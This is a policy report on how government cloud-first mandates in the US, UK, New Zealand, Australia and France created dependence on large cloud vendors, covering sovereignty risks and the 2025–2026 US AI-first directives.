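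At the time, many federal employees used a Microsoft licence called G3. The advanced security tools came only with the G5 licence, which retailed for nearly 60% more. The White House wanted Microsoft to include those tools in agencies' existing licences. An executive told ProPublica that giving them away permanently was out of the question, so Microsoft offered the G5 tools free for up to a year, along with consultants to install them.

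Microsoft's salespeople had tried for years to sell G5 to agencies, but the agencies balked at the price because they already bought some of the same functions from other companies. Earlier in 2021 Microsoft had offered a free year of a single security tool, and fewer agencies took it up than it had hoped. Microsoft intended the consultants to prevent another low uptake. They worked inside the agencies, set up the products and trained staff to use them. Former salespeople said this made the upgrades "sticky". A Microsoft vice president asked his staff to forecast which Defense Department customers would be paying for G5 once the free period ended. Microsoft called such forecasts routine.

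According to former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. Karan Sondhi, a former Microsoft salesperson who now works for a competitor, said many civilian agencies did the same.

ProPublica gave no total for the agencies' extra spending. At retail prices, an agency paying $10 million a year for G3 would pay nearly $16 million for G5. But Microsoft's salespeople also advised agencies to drop competing products that the bundle made redundant, and those savings could have covered some or all of the increase, so it is unclear whether agencies' total security bills rose. There is stronger evidence that they came to rely more on Microsoft. Sondhi said that a typical upgrade could displace half a dozen vendors or more, and two of Microsoft's rivals, Trellix and Proofpoint, said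 they had lost federal business. Companies still going through the government's security review told ProPublica that few cybersecurity contracts were left to compete for.

Microsoft said its "sole goal" was to meet an urgent request from the administration. It said agencies were free to use other vendors and were not guaranteed to buy the licences when the free period ended. The Defense Department said it had tested products from several vendors and considered the upgrade crucial to its security goals. The more expensive licence did have value, since the log that alerted the State Department to the 2023 intrusion was a premium feature. The log's usefulness also supports the White House's original request, because every customer should arguably have one.

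The offer avoided a new competition for the work. Microsoft supplied the consultants under agreements that allow the government to accept free services, and treated the licences as a 100% discount on existing contracts. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said this let the government bypass competitive bidding and locked it in for future purchases. James Nagle, a former Army contracting official, argued that the upgrades might break the rule against gifts from contractors, though he knew of no case that had applied the rule this way. Microsoft said contract teams on both sides had reviewed the deals.

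No adoption mandate required agencies to accept Microsoft's offer, but they were under pressure from Biden's May 2021 order to improve cyber defences and from the White House's public support for Microsoft's pledge. Three years later, a White House official told ProPublica that Microsoft alone was responsible for the offer and that agencies had decided for themselves to accept it. Central officials had encouraged a quick decision, but the agencies had to pay for the renewals. ProPublica has since compared the offer to the near-free AI deals that vendors made with the government in 2025.

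### Software that costs more on a rival's cloud

Vendors can also tie in customers through their software licences. If an agency has licensed a database for its own servers and wants to move it to a competitor's cloud, the vendor can make the agency buy the licences again, charge a fee for using that cloud, or forbid the move.

In November 2024 GAO reported on such terms at six randomly chosen agencies (two large, two mid-sized and two small). Officials at five had encountered the terms. Three agencies had to buy the same licences again for use in the cloud, two faced extra charges for running software on another company's cloud, and three had vendors that required or encouraged them to use the vendor's own cloud. One agency had to pay a contractor to regain ownership of its data when the contract ended. None of the agencies that reported higher costs could say how much more they had paid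 or would pay.

GAO's earlier audit, *DOD Software Licenses* (2023), found similar problems at all three Defense Department components it examined, but in only two of six projects.

The agencies told GAO that they had encountered few of these practices and that the effects had not been significant. That may be right, but agencies that don't track the extra cost can't easily judge its size. The audits show that restrictive licences are common but don't establish that they are expensive.

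Some agencies were tied to their vendors without any such terms. Officials told GAO that they had configured their software to work with particular large cloud vendors, and that changing it to suit another would be "cost prohibitive". The rewriting cost in the example above also arises without restrictive terms, and it grows as the agency makes fuller use of the service.

The Office of Personnel Management was the only agency that reported no restrictive practices. It was consolidating its systems in a single vendor's cloud, and GAO warned that this made lock-in more likely. An agency that doesn't plan to change vendors may never notice restrictions on doing so.

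### The British market decision

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator, studied dependence across the whole market, including private companies that no government had told to use the cloud. British customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud infrastructure and platforms in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded in July that competition was not working well.

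| Share of supply in 2024 | Infrastructure | Platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed provider each year. This doesn't prove that customers are trapped, because satisfied customers also stay, and customers told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that cloud companies offered quality and innovation. But the CMA also found that Microsoft and AWS had for years earned returns well above their cost of capital, and satisfaction alone does not explain those returns. Many customers thought the costs of switching or using several clouds outweighed the benefits. The CMA calculated that if prices were a hypothetical 5% above those in a well-functioning market, British customers would be overpaying by about £500 million a year.

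The CMA identified several barriers to leaving a cloud vendor. Vendors charged customers egress fees to move data out of their clouds. Each vendor's services worked differently, and staff trained on one vendor's cloud often lacked the skills for another. Microsoft also made some of its software more expensive or unavailable on rival clouds. In some cases AWS and Google paid Microsoft more for a product than Microsoft charged its own cloud customers for it.

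The CMA recommended that its board consider giving Microsoft and AWS "strategic market status", rather than imposing remedies itself. This legal designation would let the regulator set binding rules for each company. On 25 March 2026 the board chose a milder course for the cloud. According to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026), both companies agreed to give British customers who switch at least 180 days to move their data out free of charge, and to reduce the fees for using several clouds at once. The earlier limits were 60 days for Microsoft and 90 for AWS. Both companies also promised to connect their data centres directly to those of competitors.

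Both companies' commitments to the regulator were non-binding, as Tech Policy Press pointed out. But the companies also agreed to write the new fee terms into customers' contracts, so customers should be able to enforce those terms.

By October 2026 AWS and Microsoft had dropped the switching fees and begun connecting their data centres to those of competitors, starting with Google (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*). The CMA still wanted them to make it easier to manage user accounts across clouds and move systems between providers. It plans another review in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full investigation.

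The CMA found no material progress on licensing, and in May 2026 it opened an investigation into Microsoft's business software. On 16 October it proposed giving Microsoft strategic market status for operating systems, office software, security tools, server software and databases. Microsoft disagreed, saying all its products were open and worked with others. The CMA must decide by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

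Ending the fees removes only part of the cost of leaving. In the invented example, free data transfer would cut that cost from $4.5 million to $4.3 million, still more than the $4 million premium, so the agency would stay. The CMA found that egress fees matter most to small customers and to those that store a lot of data relative to their other cloud spending. Most large agencies would probably gain more from software that runs on several clouds without being rewritten than from free data transfer.

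### The case for fewer vendors

Committing to one vendor can also save an agency money, because cloud companies give discounts to customers that promise to spend a set amount. The CMA found that these agreements did not harm competition in their current form, because rivals could profitably compete against them. It reached a similar view on cloud credits, the free allowances that vendors offer to attract customers, though it warned that they could become harmful if they grew. A discount therefore benefits an agency if the saving exceeds what the agency will later pay because it can't easily leave.

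Products from a single supplier can also be simpler to secure. Steve Faehl, who leads security for Microsoft's federal business, told ProPublica that a bundle closes gaps by replacing a "patchwork of solutions". GAO's audits of cloud security offer some support for this, because agencies struggled most with the security tasks that were their own responsibility, and an agency with fewer products has fewer settings to get wrong.

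However, relying on one supplier concentrates risk, as the stolen Microsoft key showed in 2023. In May 2024, Senators Ron Wyden and Eric Schmitt complained to the Defense Department that it was not pursuing a multi-vendor approach. An agency that standardizes on Microsoft benefits from the simplicity, but the added risk falls on the whole government. Agencies have little reason to consider that risk, so only a central body such as OMB is likely to limit it. According to ProPublica, Biden ordered the government in January 2025 to mitigate the risks that had followed from his 2021 request.

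The Pentagon did move away from relying on one cloud company. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft a contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, saying the contract no longer met its needs. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded a replacement, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which compete for individual orders.

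The new contract lets the department choose among companies whenever it orders something new, which JEDI would not have done. It does less for systems already running on one company's cloud, because the department would still bear the full cost of moving them. It also covers cloud infrastructure, not office software. The military branches began paying for Microsoft's G5 in 2022 and 2023, around the time the four-company contract began. The Pentagon therefore increased competition among its suppliers of computing power while becoming more dependent on Microsoft for e-mail, documents and security tools.

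### Protections that worked and clauses that went unused

The agencies in GAO's 2024 audit protected themselves best with decisions they made before they were committed to a vendor. All five that had met restrictive licences had contracts with several cloud providers, so a project could avoid a vendor with bad terms. Two had bought licences from other sellers on better terms. One offset the cost of buying its licences again by negotiating other terms in the same contract. Another kept a system on its own servers because moving it would have meant paying for the software twice. Under a strict cloud mandate, that agency would have had to justify keeping the system there or pay the extra cost of moving it.

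These accounts come from the officials involved, and the Social Security Administration had no documents to support its claim to have avoided a cost. But all the measures are plausible because the agencies still had an alternative when they used them.

Rights to leave have been less useful. The CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* shows that the large vendors already had free switching programmes when the regulator reached its 2025 decision, which still listed egress fees as a key barrier. The programmes' time limits may be one reason. Few large customers could have left within the earlier limits of 60 or 90 days, given that the White House in 2010 gave US agencies 12 months to move a single service. Even the new 180-day limit is short for a big department. Some customers may also not have known about the offers, since AWS made its programme more prominent only in October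 2025.

US agencies also had protections on paper. OMB had advised them since 2011 to make sure they could move their services to another provider. NASA guidance recommends that the agency's cloud contracts specify how another company would take over the work. Such a clause is of little use unless the agency also keeps its software portable and has tested a move on a small scale. In 2016, GAO found that some agencies' cloud contracts did not even specify enforceable consequences for a vendor that failed to meet the contract's terms.

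Agencies also need someone whose job is to use these rights. None of the six agencies in GAO's 2024 audit had fully assigned responsibility for managing restrictive licences. GAO recommended that each do so and issue proper guidance, and all but the Justice Department agreed. In April 2026 GAO's web page still listed all 12 recommendations as open, though its notes described replies due in May 2025 as pending and may have been out of date.

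## 2013 to 2026: cloud mandates abroad and the question of sovereignty

A ministry in London, Wellington or Paris that can't afford to leave Microsoft or Amazon depends on a company that must obey a foreign government, while a US agency in the same position depends on a company under its own country's law. Many governments face this problem, because most high-income countries have adopted cloud-first policies, according to the World Bank's *Role of Governments in Promoting Cloud Adoption*.

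### The British, New Zealand and Australian orders

New Zealand issued its order in 2012, and Britain and Australia followed in 2013. All three governments have since rewritten their orders, and the versions below are as of December 2026.

| | United Kingdom | New Zealand | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last major revision | June 2023 | April 2023 | July 2026 |
| Main rule | Default to the public cloud | Use the public cloud where possible, and do not invest in government-run servers | Use the cloud for new projects and upgrades |
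| Whom it binds | Central government | Government organizations | Departments and agencies that are legally part of the Commonwealth |
| How to avoid it | Show evidence for the decision and its value for money | Meet set criteria or get the approval of the Government Chief Digital Officer | Justify an alternative |
| Latest reported result | About 60% of public-sector systems in the cloud (2025) | 32.5% of public service systems in the cloud (2023) | None yet |

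In Britain, the Government Digital Service checks hosting plans as part of its control of technology spending, so a department that wants its own servers has to justify the choice to outsiders. The *Government Cloud First policy* allows private and shared clouds in specific circumstances, and under it, systems that handle SECRET or TOP SECRET information will probably need something other than the public cloud. That limit affects few systems, because Britain cut its data classification levels from six to three in 2014. The World Bank reports that more than 90% of government data then fell into the lowest level, "official", which departments could store in the public cloud without restriction.

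In 2019 the government reviewed whether the policy suited every public body and always saved money. Computer Weekly reported that it left the policy unchanged five months later. By 2025 officials considered 60% a good result compared with big private companies and other countries. They also acknowledged, in *Government's Cloud First Policy is 12!*, that departments were struggling to move their remaining old systems, find skilled staff and manage security concerns.

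New Zealand reported less progress. In the government's *Proposals for refreshing the Cloud First policy and strengthening cloud adoption*, two ministers told the Cabinet in 2023 that uptake was "uneven and lower than expected" after a decade. The British and New Zealand percentages may rest on different definitions of a system. The ministers' explanation was similar to what US auditors had found. They said agencies did not understand the policy and lacked skilled staff. Many could not easily pay for an old system and its replacement at the same time, and their budgets were better suited to buying servers than to paying monthly bills.

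The ministers' remedy was the ban on investing in government-run servers. They wanted agencies to plan their move off old systems instead of spending more on equipment that might do less, cost more and carry greater risk. The ban also brings exceptions to the Chief Digital Officer's attention. No agency the ministers consulted expected substantial difficulties, because the ban allowed for unusual needs. This suggests that the ban mostly forces agencies to explain why they need an exception. The ministers wrote that policy alone would not "move the dial on cloud uptake".

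No newer official figure shows whether the ban worked. In October 2025 Microsoft's managing director in New Zealand was still urging faster adoption (Sorenson, 2025, *Unlocking the productivity dividend of digital government for New Zealand*), but Microsoft would profit from it. The New Zealand government's *Cloud First policy* now also requires each agency to have a multi-cloud policy so that it does not depend too much on any supplier. *Refreshing the Cloud First policy and strengthening cloud adoption* (New Zealand government, 2023), the minute of the Cabinet committee that approved the ban, does not include this requirement among its decisions.

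### Australia's 2026 policy and the objections to it

Australia's early mandate covered any new technology service and any replacement for an existing one, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Australian government updates cloud policy*. A later strategy replaced it and gave agencies more power over security certifications, as iTnews' *DTA pushes Commonwealth to adopt more cloud* reported. The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) published the current policy in December 2025, and it took effect on 1 July 2026.

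Besides moving systems, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Policy requirements* obliges agencies to prepare exit strategies and data migration plans, negotiate wherever possible to remove contract terms that restrict them from moving data, and follow a government direction on foreign ownership and control of technology. In the US, Kundra had offered similar ideas about leaving a vendor, but only as advice.

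The DTA left the main rule less clear. It wrote that agencies "must" adopt cloud solutions unless they can justify an alternative, but in the introduction to the same requirement it asked them only to consider the cloud and to move "where it makes sense to do so". iTnews' *DTA in push to drive up government cloud use* concluded that departments could apparently still buy their own servers.

Critics raised three objections in Computer Weekly's *Australian government cloud mandate sparks migration warnings*. Adrian Wong of the research firm Gartner argued that some older software is a poor fit for the cloud and can cost more to run there. Agencies under pressure to retire old systems may copy them across unchanged, which often fails. Ben Henshaw of SUSE warned about lock-in, arguing that public cloud companies have no commercial interest in making it easy to leave. SUSE sells open-source software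 and would gain if agencies shared his worry, but the policy does leave a gap, since agencies must design systems they can move, yet the DTA only encourages them to choose services with open standards. Vinayak Sreedhar of ManageEngine, another supplier, said that governments almost always spend too little on skills.

Wong's objection is weaker than it would have been against the US order of 2010, because Australia set no quota of systems to move and allows exceptions. The skills shortage is a more serious problem, since it slowed the US and New Zealand. The policy had been in force for only five months by December 2026, so nobody can judge its results yet. The DTA plans to review it every year (Digital Transformation Agency, 2025).

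### Foreign law that reaches the data

Sovereignty covers three risks that governments often treat as one. Foreign law may give investigators access to data, a foreign order may cut off a service, and a country may have nobody able to take over if a supplier stops providing a service.

The best-known example of foreign access is the US CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data). In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for a customer's e-mails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court ruled in its favour in 2016. Congress ended the dispute in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires companies under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid legal demand, even if the data is outside the United States.

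The CLOUD Act's reach depends on who controls the data, so storing data in its own country may not protect a government. New Zealand's ministers called this kind of exposure to foreign law "jurisdictional risk" and preferred that agencies eventually keep RESTRICTED information, the lowest national security marking, in data centres inside the country. If an agency moves such files from Microsoft servers in Sydney to Microsoft servers in Auckland, New Zealand's courts gain more power over them, but Microsoft still controls them, so the CLOUD Act still applies.

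The ministers wrote that the risk should not be overstated and would very rarely be a conclusive reason to avoid the cloud. The CLOUD Act partly supports that view, because it does not allow bulk collection and investigators need a warrant, court order or subpoena. Britain and Australia have also signed agreements with the United States under the act, which let investigators on each side request data directly from the other side's companies. However, US intelligence agencies have collected foreigners' communications from American companies under a separate law. Foreign access can also come through a vendor's staff. The Pentagon, for example, found that engineers in China were helping to maintain its systems.

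In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, under oath. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but that it had never happened. His answer confirms the legal exposure but gives no reason to think anyone has yet used it against the French state, though outsiders would struggle to find out.

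### A foreign order that cuts off a service

US sanctions generally forbid American companies to do business with the people named in them, so a cloud company may have to close an account whatever its contract says. In February 2025 President Trump authorized sanctions against the International Criminal Court in The Hague over its investigations of Israel and the United States, and named its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, as a target. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's e-mail account and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

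Microsoft disputed the implication that it had cut off the court, saying that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court and had been in contact with it throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. In both versions, Khan lost his account and the court kept its service, but neither version makes clear who decided to disconnect him or how much choice the court had. Later that year the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company that the German government owns.

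A clearer case came in July 2025, when the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft suspended Nayara's services, and Reuters reported that Nayara went to court in Delhi to get them back. Microsoft restored them within days. An American company had interrupted an Indian company's work because of a European decision, although India had imposed no sanctions of its own.

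Neither case involved a national government losing its cloud services. That is unlikely, because a government would have more ways to retaliate than a court or a refinery, and an American vendor that cut off a government would lose many foreign customers. But a government whose e-mail, payments and police records all run on one company's cloud would suffer far more from a cutoff than Nayara did.

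### No local company able to take over

A government that lost a service would need another provider with enough computing capacity, suitable software and trained staff. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) puts European providers' share of the EU cloud market at 29% in 2017 and 15% in 2022, with no recovery since. Three non-European companies control more than 70% of the market. Even a government willing to pay the full cost of switching might find no European company able to take on its systems at short notice.

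Britain has lost some of its domestic alternatives to Amazon and Microsoft. ITPro's *Government encourages 'cloud-first' strategy against backdrop of G-cloud iii launch* reported that when the government launched its cloud-first policy in 2013, Cabinet Office minister Francis Maude said its G-Cloud marketplace was "open to a wider range of companies", most of them small or medium-sized. Ten years later, Computer Weekly reported that Amazon and Microsoft were winning far more of the government's cloud business and that several smaller British suppliers had gone out of business. One of them, UKCloud, which specialized in public-sector customers, went into liquidation in October 2022.

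The three risks call for different protections. The table gives a rough judgment of how far four common arrangements go.

| Arrangement | Foreign access to data | Cut-off by foreign order | No local replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company stores the data locally | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| American company stores files that only the customer can decrypt | Much lower for stored files | Remains | Remains |
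| Local company runs American software under licence | Lower | Service continues at first, but updates may stop | Somewhat lower |
| Local company runs open-source software | Lower | Lower, apart from imported hardware | Lower if the company is large enough |

Encryption helps least with services that must read the data to do their job, such as e-mail systems that scan messages for viruses.

### France puts a condition in the order

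France included sovereignty requirements in its cloud mandate. In July 2021 a prime minister's circular made the cloud the default for the state's new digital projects. It also required any commercial cloud service holding particularly sensitive data to have SecNumCloud certification from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, or an equivalent certification, and to be beyond the reach of non-European law. A 2024 law made protecting such data a legal duty of the state.

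Since 2022, SecNumCloud has covered ownership as well as security. Certified providers must be headquartered in the EU. No single non-EU shareholder may hold more than 24% of the company, and non-EU shareholders together may hold no more than 39%. These rules are meant to stop a foreign parent company from controlling the data, because control is the CLOUD Act's test. An auditor can check ownership limits more easily than a vendor's promise to resist foreign demands.

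The rules still allow American technology. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales, received the certification in December 2025 for a cloud built on Google's software. Google does not operate the service or hold the data, so a US warrant served on Google should not give US authorities access to it. But S3NS depends on Google for updates, and its service would become less secure over time if it stopped receiving security fixes.

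### Where EU rules stood in late 2026

The EU first tried to put similar conditions into a cloud security certificate for all its members. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, drafted the scheme, and some early versions included protection against foreign law at the highest certification level. Member states disagreed, and the 2024 draft dropped those conditions. In June 2026 the Commission acknowledged that the EU had still not adopted the scheme. The Commission now considers technical certification unsuited to sovereignty questions.

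In October 2025 the Commission also invited bids for sovereign cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years and published the criteria for judging them. It set minimum levels for eight objectives, including legal exposure, control of operations and the origin of the supply chain, and then scored bidders on how far they exceeded the minimums. Unlike the French ownership limits, this scoring lets a provider that meets every minimum make up for weakness in one area with strength in another.

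The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would extend this approach to public buyers across the EU. The Commission had aimed to have it ready by December 2025, according to CMS's *The comeback is on* (2025), but proposed it on 3 June 2026. Cloud services could earn recognition at one of four levels of sovereignty. Each member state would assess its risks and decide which level each public service needs. Buyers could also buy jointly and give credit for value added in the EU. The legislative tracker BILL lists both self-assessment and independent audit as ways to check a service, though self-assessment by the vendor would give the buyer no independent assurance.

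None of this was law by December 2026. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree. In November, Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026) reported that Parliament had presented a report on the proposal and that members wanted the act to give Europe more control over essential technologies. On 18 November, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed the proposal as legislation in progress.

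Commentators disagree about how strict the act would be. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) reported that no US provider could legally meet its standards because of the CLOUD Act. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), which Irion wrote with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It found that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at the lowest level, that the second level would allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements with the large US companies, and that the third would generally exclude foreign control but allow exceptions for approved countries. This analysis is more detailed and the better guide, and it suggests that the act would probably preserve most of the present dependence on US providers.

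### What sovereign services cost and what they still depend on

New Zealand's ministers expected that hosting data at home might cost more than using services abroad, and that local data centres would take time to offer a wide range of services. A ministry that insists on a local provider may therefore wait longer for new tools, or go without them.

How much extra a government should pay for a sovereign service depends on what it would lose in a cut-off. In an invented example, an ordinary service costs a ministry £10 million a year and a sovereign one costs £12 million. If a sudden cut-off would cost £100 million, and the sovereign service would prevent it, the extra £2 million is worth paying only when the chance of a cut-off is above 2% a year. For a system whose loss would cost £1 billion, the threshold falls to 0.2%. This suggests keeping sovereign services for a small number of critical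 systems. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, supports a version of this in its *Cloud AI Development Act*, asking that the EU's four levels reflect the sensitivity of each use.

The comparison must also include security. A small national provider may protect data from a US warrant but be worse at keeping out criminals, who attack government systems far more often than foreign prosecutors request the data in them. The certification schemes try to address this by testing security as well as ownership.

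The strongest objection to locally run services is that they still rely on US technology. Warso and Irion point out that the EU proposal covers dependence on foreign software but leaves out hardware, which a cloud also needs. No single European country can become fully independent in the near future. But a locally run service keeps working for a while after a foreign supplier stops helping, which can give the government time to find a replacement.

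### Whether the mandates caused the dependence

The mandates probably sped up a change that was already under way. European providers lost market share among all customers, including companies that were under no mandate. New Zealand moved less than a third of its systems to the cloud in a decade under its mandate. In Britain, the shift towards Amazon and Microsoft sped up after both opened data centres in the country, several years after the mandate took effect, which suggests that the mandate alone was not enough.

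Other central government decisions seem to have had more influence on which companies won the business. Britain's Cabinet Office pushed central departments to standardize their office software, and almost all of them now run Microsoft 365. It also negotiated preferential prices with large cloud companies, which gave departments another reason to choose them. Because of the 2014 change in data classification, few departments had a security reason to look elsewhere. Computer Weekly quoted one critic, Sayers, as saying the government had put "a lot of critical eggs" into offshore platforms despite its own classification policy.

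A government can also order its agencies into the cloud without sending them to a foreign company. In 2012 Moldova adopted a strategy that required public bodies to use a shared government platform, MCloud, and barred them from building their own central servers. In 2022 South Korea worked with five local technology companies on a private cloud for its government. Both examples show that dependence on US companies results more from the terms of an order and the available suppliers than from the decision to use the cloud, though neither shows that a domestic cloud is as good or as cheap as Amazon's.

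None of the three English-speaking governments excludes foreign-owned suppliers in its current order. Britain would find it harder to exclude them now than in 2013, because about 60% of its public-sector systems are already in the cloud and a new ownership condition would force many departments to pay to switch suppliers. France applied its condition before most of its sensitive systems had moved to the cloud.

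## 2025 to 2026: what the AI-first directives order

On 3 April 2025 OMB, which had ordered agencies to move to the cloud 15 years earlier, replaced two Biden administration memos on AI with two new ones, one on how agencies use AI and the other on how they buy it. The Pentagon issued its own AI strategy in January 2026, and President Trump sent a memorandum on AI to the national security agencies that June. These orders differ greatly in how strongly they push agencies to adopt AI.

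The official reason for the April memos was that agencies were moving too slowly. In the White House (2025) announcement, Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind "largely due to unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

### The memo on using AI

OMB's memo M-25-21 (2025) covers all executive agencies but excludes AI that is part of a national security system. OMB told agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and to remove unnecessary requirements that hold AI back. It set dates for other things, but it did not set a number of AI systems to adopt, make AI the default, or ask agencies to justify choosing something else. This is weaker than a duty to consider the technology first, the mildest of the three strengths of mandate.

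| Due date | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Appoint a Chief AI Officer |
| 2 July 2025 | Set up an AI governance board (major agencies only) |
| 30 September 2025 | Publish a compliance plan and, for major agencies, a strategy for removing barriers to AI |
| 29 December 2025 | Update internal policies on IT, data, cybersecurity and privacy |
| 3 April 2026 | Document the minimum safeguards for high-impact AI |

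These dates all apply to officials, documents or safeguards. In December 2010, by contrast, the White House set dates for cloud migration but none for a common security check.

The safeguards apply only to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. OMB listed 15 categories that it presumes to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects, deciding who qualifies for benefits, and hiring or firing federal employees. An official who thinks a use in one of these categories does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer. For high-impact uses, agencies must:

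- test the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects how it will be used;
- complete an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, data, costs and possible harms;
- monitor it afterwards for poor performance and harm to people;
- train the staff who operate it;
- keep people in charge of it, with a fail-safe where practicable;
- give people affected by its decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal;
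- offer users and the public a way to give feedback, where appropriate.

If an agency uses AI to score grant applications and its staff normally fund those with the highest scores, the score is a principal basis for the decision, so the use is high-impact even though a person approves each grant. The agency might test the AI on past applications with known results. If it cannot see inside the model, it may send the AI questions and study the answers, or give the vendor test data and receive the results. An agency reviewer who did not help develop the system must comment on the impact assessment, and the comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. A rejected applicant should be able to have a person review the decision. If the agency used the same AI only to correct spelling in its letters, none of these safeguards would apply.

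OMB told agencies to let trained officials accept the risk "at the lowest appropriate level". The security rules, by contrast, require a senior official to sign an authorization to operate, and the second April memo confirms that AI systems still need one. A grant-scoring system therefore needs one signature for its security and another for its use. A programme manager probably understands the use better than a chief information officer does. But a junior official will find it harder to refuse when the agency's leaders want the system, and OMB has told those leaders to promote AI.

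An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision and must certify the waiver each year, report it to OMB within 30 days, and publish a summary unless the law or government policy prevents it. The reporting rules make waivers visible, but the second ground is broad, and the official who grants waivers is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency.

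Pilots are also exempt if the Chief AI Officer certifies them and they are of "limited scale and duration". OMB set no maximum for either, so an AI pilot could spread as GCC High did during its review, and an agency could come to depend on it before anyone applies the safeguards.

If a high-impact use of AI does not comply, the agency must safely end that use. This requirement is the clearest improvement on the cloud policies, because neither Cloud First nor Cloud Smart explained how an agency could withdraw a service that its staff used every day.

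### The memo on buying AI

OMB Director Russell Vought's memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), sets rules for AI contracts. Contracts must include terms that reduce the cost of changing vendors, such as the right to move data and models, rights to code produced under the contract, and clear prices. They must also permanently forbid vendors to train commercial AI on an agency's non-public data unless the agency explicitly agrees. The agency and vendor should have a plan for transferring the data before a contract ends.

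Vought also required contracts to let agencies keep testing the AI after purchase. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data that it has defined and that the vendor should not be able to see, so that the vendor cannot tune the product to the test. The vendor may run the tests instead, but it must supply enough detail for others to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable. A contract may not stop an agency from sharing the results internally.

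The rules on updates are looser. A vendor can change a model after the agency has tested it, and Vought only encouraged agencies to require that new versions meet performance standards before release and asked them to consider requiring notice of new features. The memo also excludes common commercial products with AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. An agency could therefore acquire a good deal of AI through updates to its existing software without applying these rules.

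The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and renewals exercised after that date. It provides no way to waive the contract terms, though phrases such as "where practicable" leave agencies some discretion.

### The Pentagon's strategy

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, issued a much stronger order. Its strategy memo to senior leaders of 9 January 2026 directs the whole department to become an "AI-first" fighting force (Department of War, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth chose seven flagship projects, which had six months to hold a first demonstration. They include Swarm Forge, a competition to find new ways of fighting with and against AI, and GenAI.mil, a website that gives three million staff access to leading AI models.

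Hegseth also gave each military department, combatant command and defence agency 30 days to name at least three further projects. In 2010 Kundra gave agencies three months to name three cloud services.

The most demanding deadline applies to updates. Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of public release, and he made this a primary criterion for buying them. Adding a model to an already authorized platform takes less work than reviewing a new cloud service, but FedRAMP's board reviews took more than five months on average in 2018. A tester with 30 days would have to reuse much of the evidence from the previous model, and the new one may behave differently.

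Hegseth listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and hiring. He set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quoted him calling such barriers "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the strategy, he wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

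That may be true for some military uses. A drone-detection tool that is wrong one time in ten could save lives if the alternative is no detection. But Hegseth applied the claim to the whole department, including its office work. He named a single accountable leader for each flagship project but nobody to sign for the risk of a particular model. The department's authorizing officials presumably still do that, knowing that their secretary considers delay the greater danger.

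Hegseth also gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. AI companies often publish policies that forbid some uses of their models, and the department no longer wants limits stricter than the law. Under these terms, the department alone decides whether a lawful use is wise.

The strategy does contain a strong rule against lock-in. Programme managers must require designs whose parts other companies can replace or connect to without help from the main contractor. This rule also serves the Pentagon's demand for speed, because an agency that changes models every few months needs such designs.

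### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026 Trump extended the push to the intelligence agencies and others that run national security systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden memorandum and blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It requires agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay. The order is stronger than OMB's memos, but it is weaker than the Pentagon's strategy because it doesn't set a number of systems or a date for using them.

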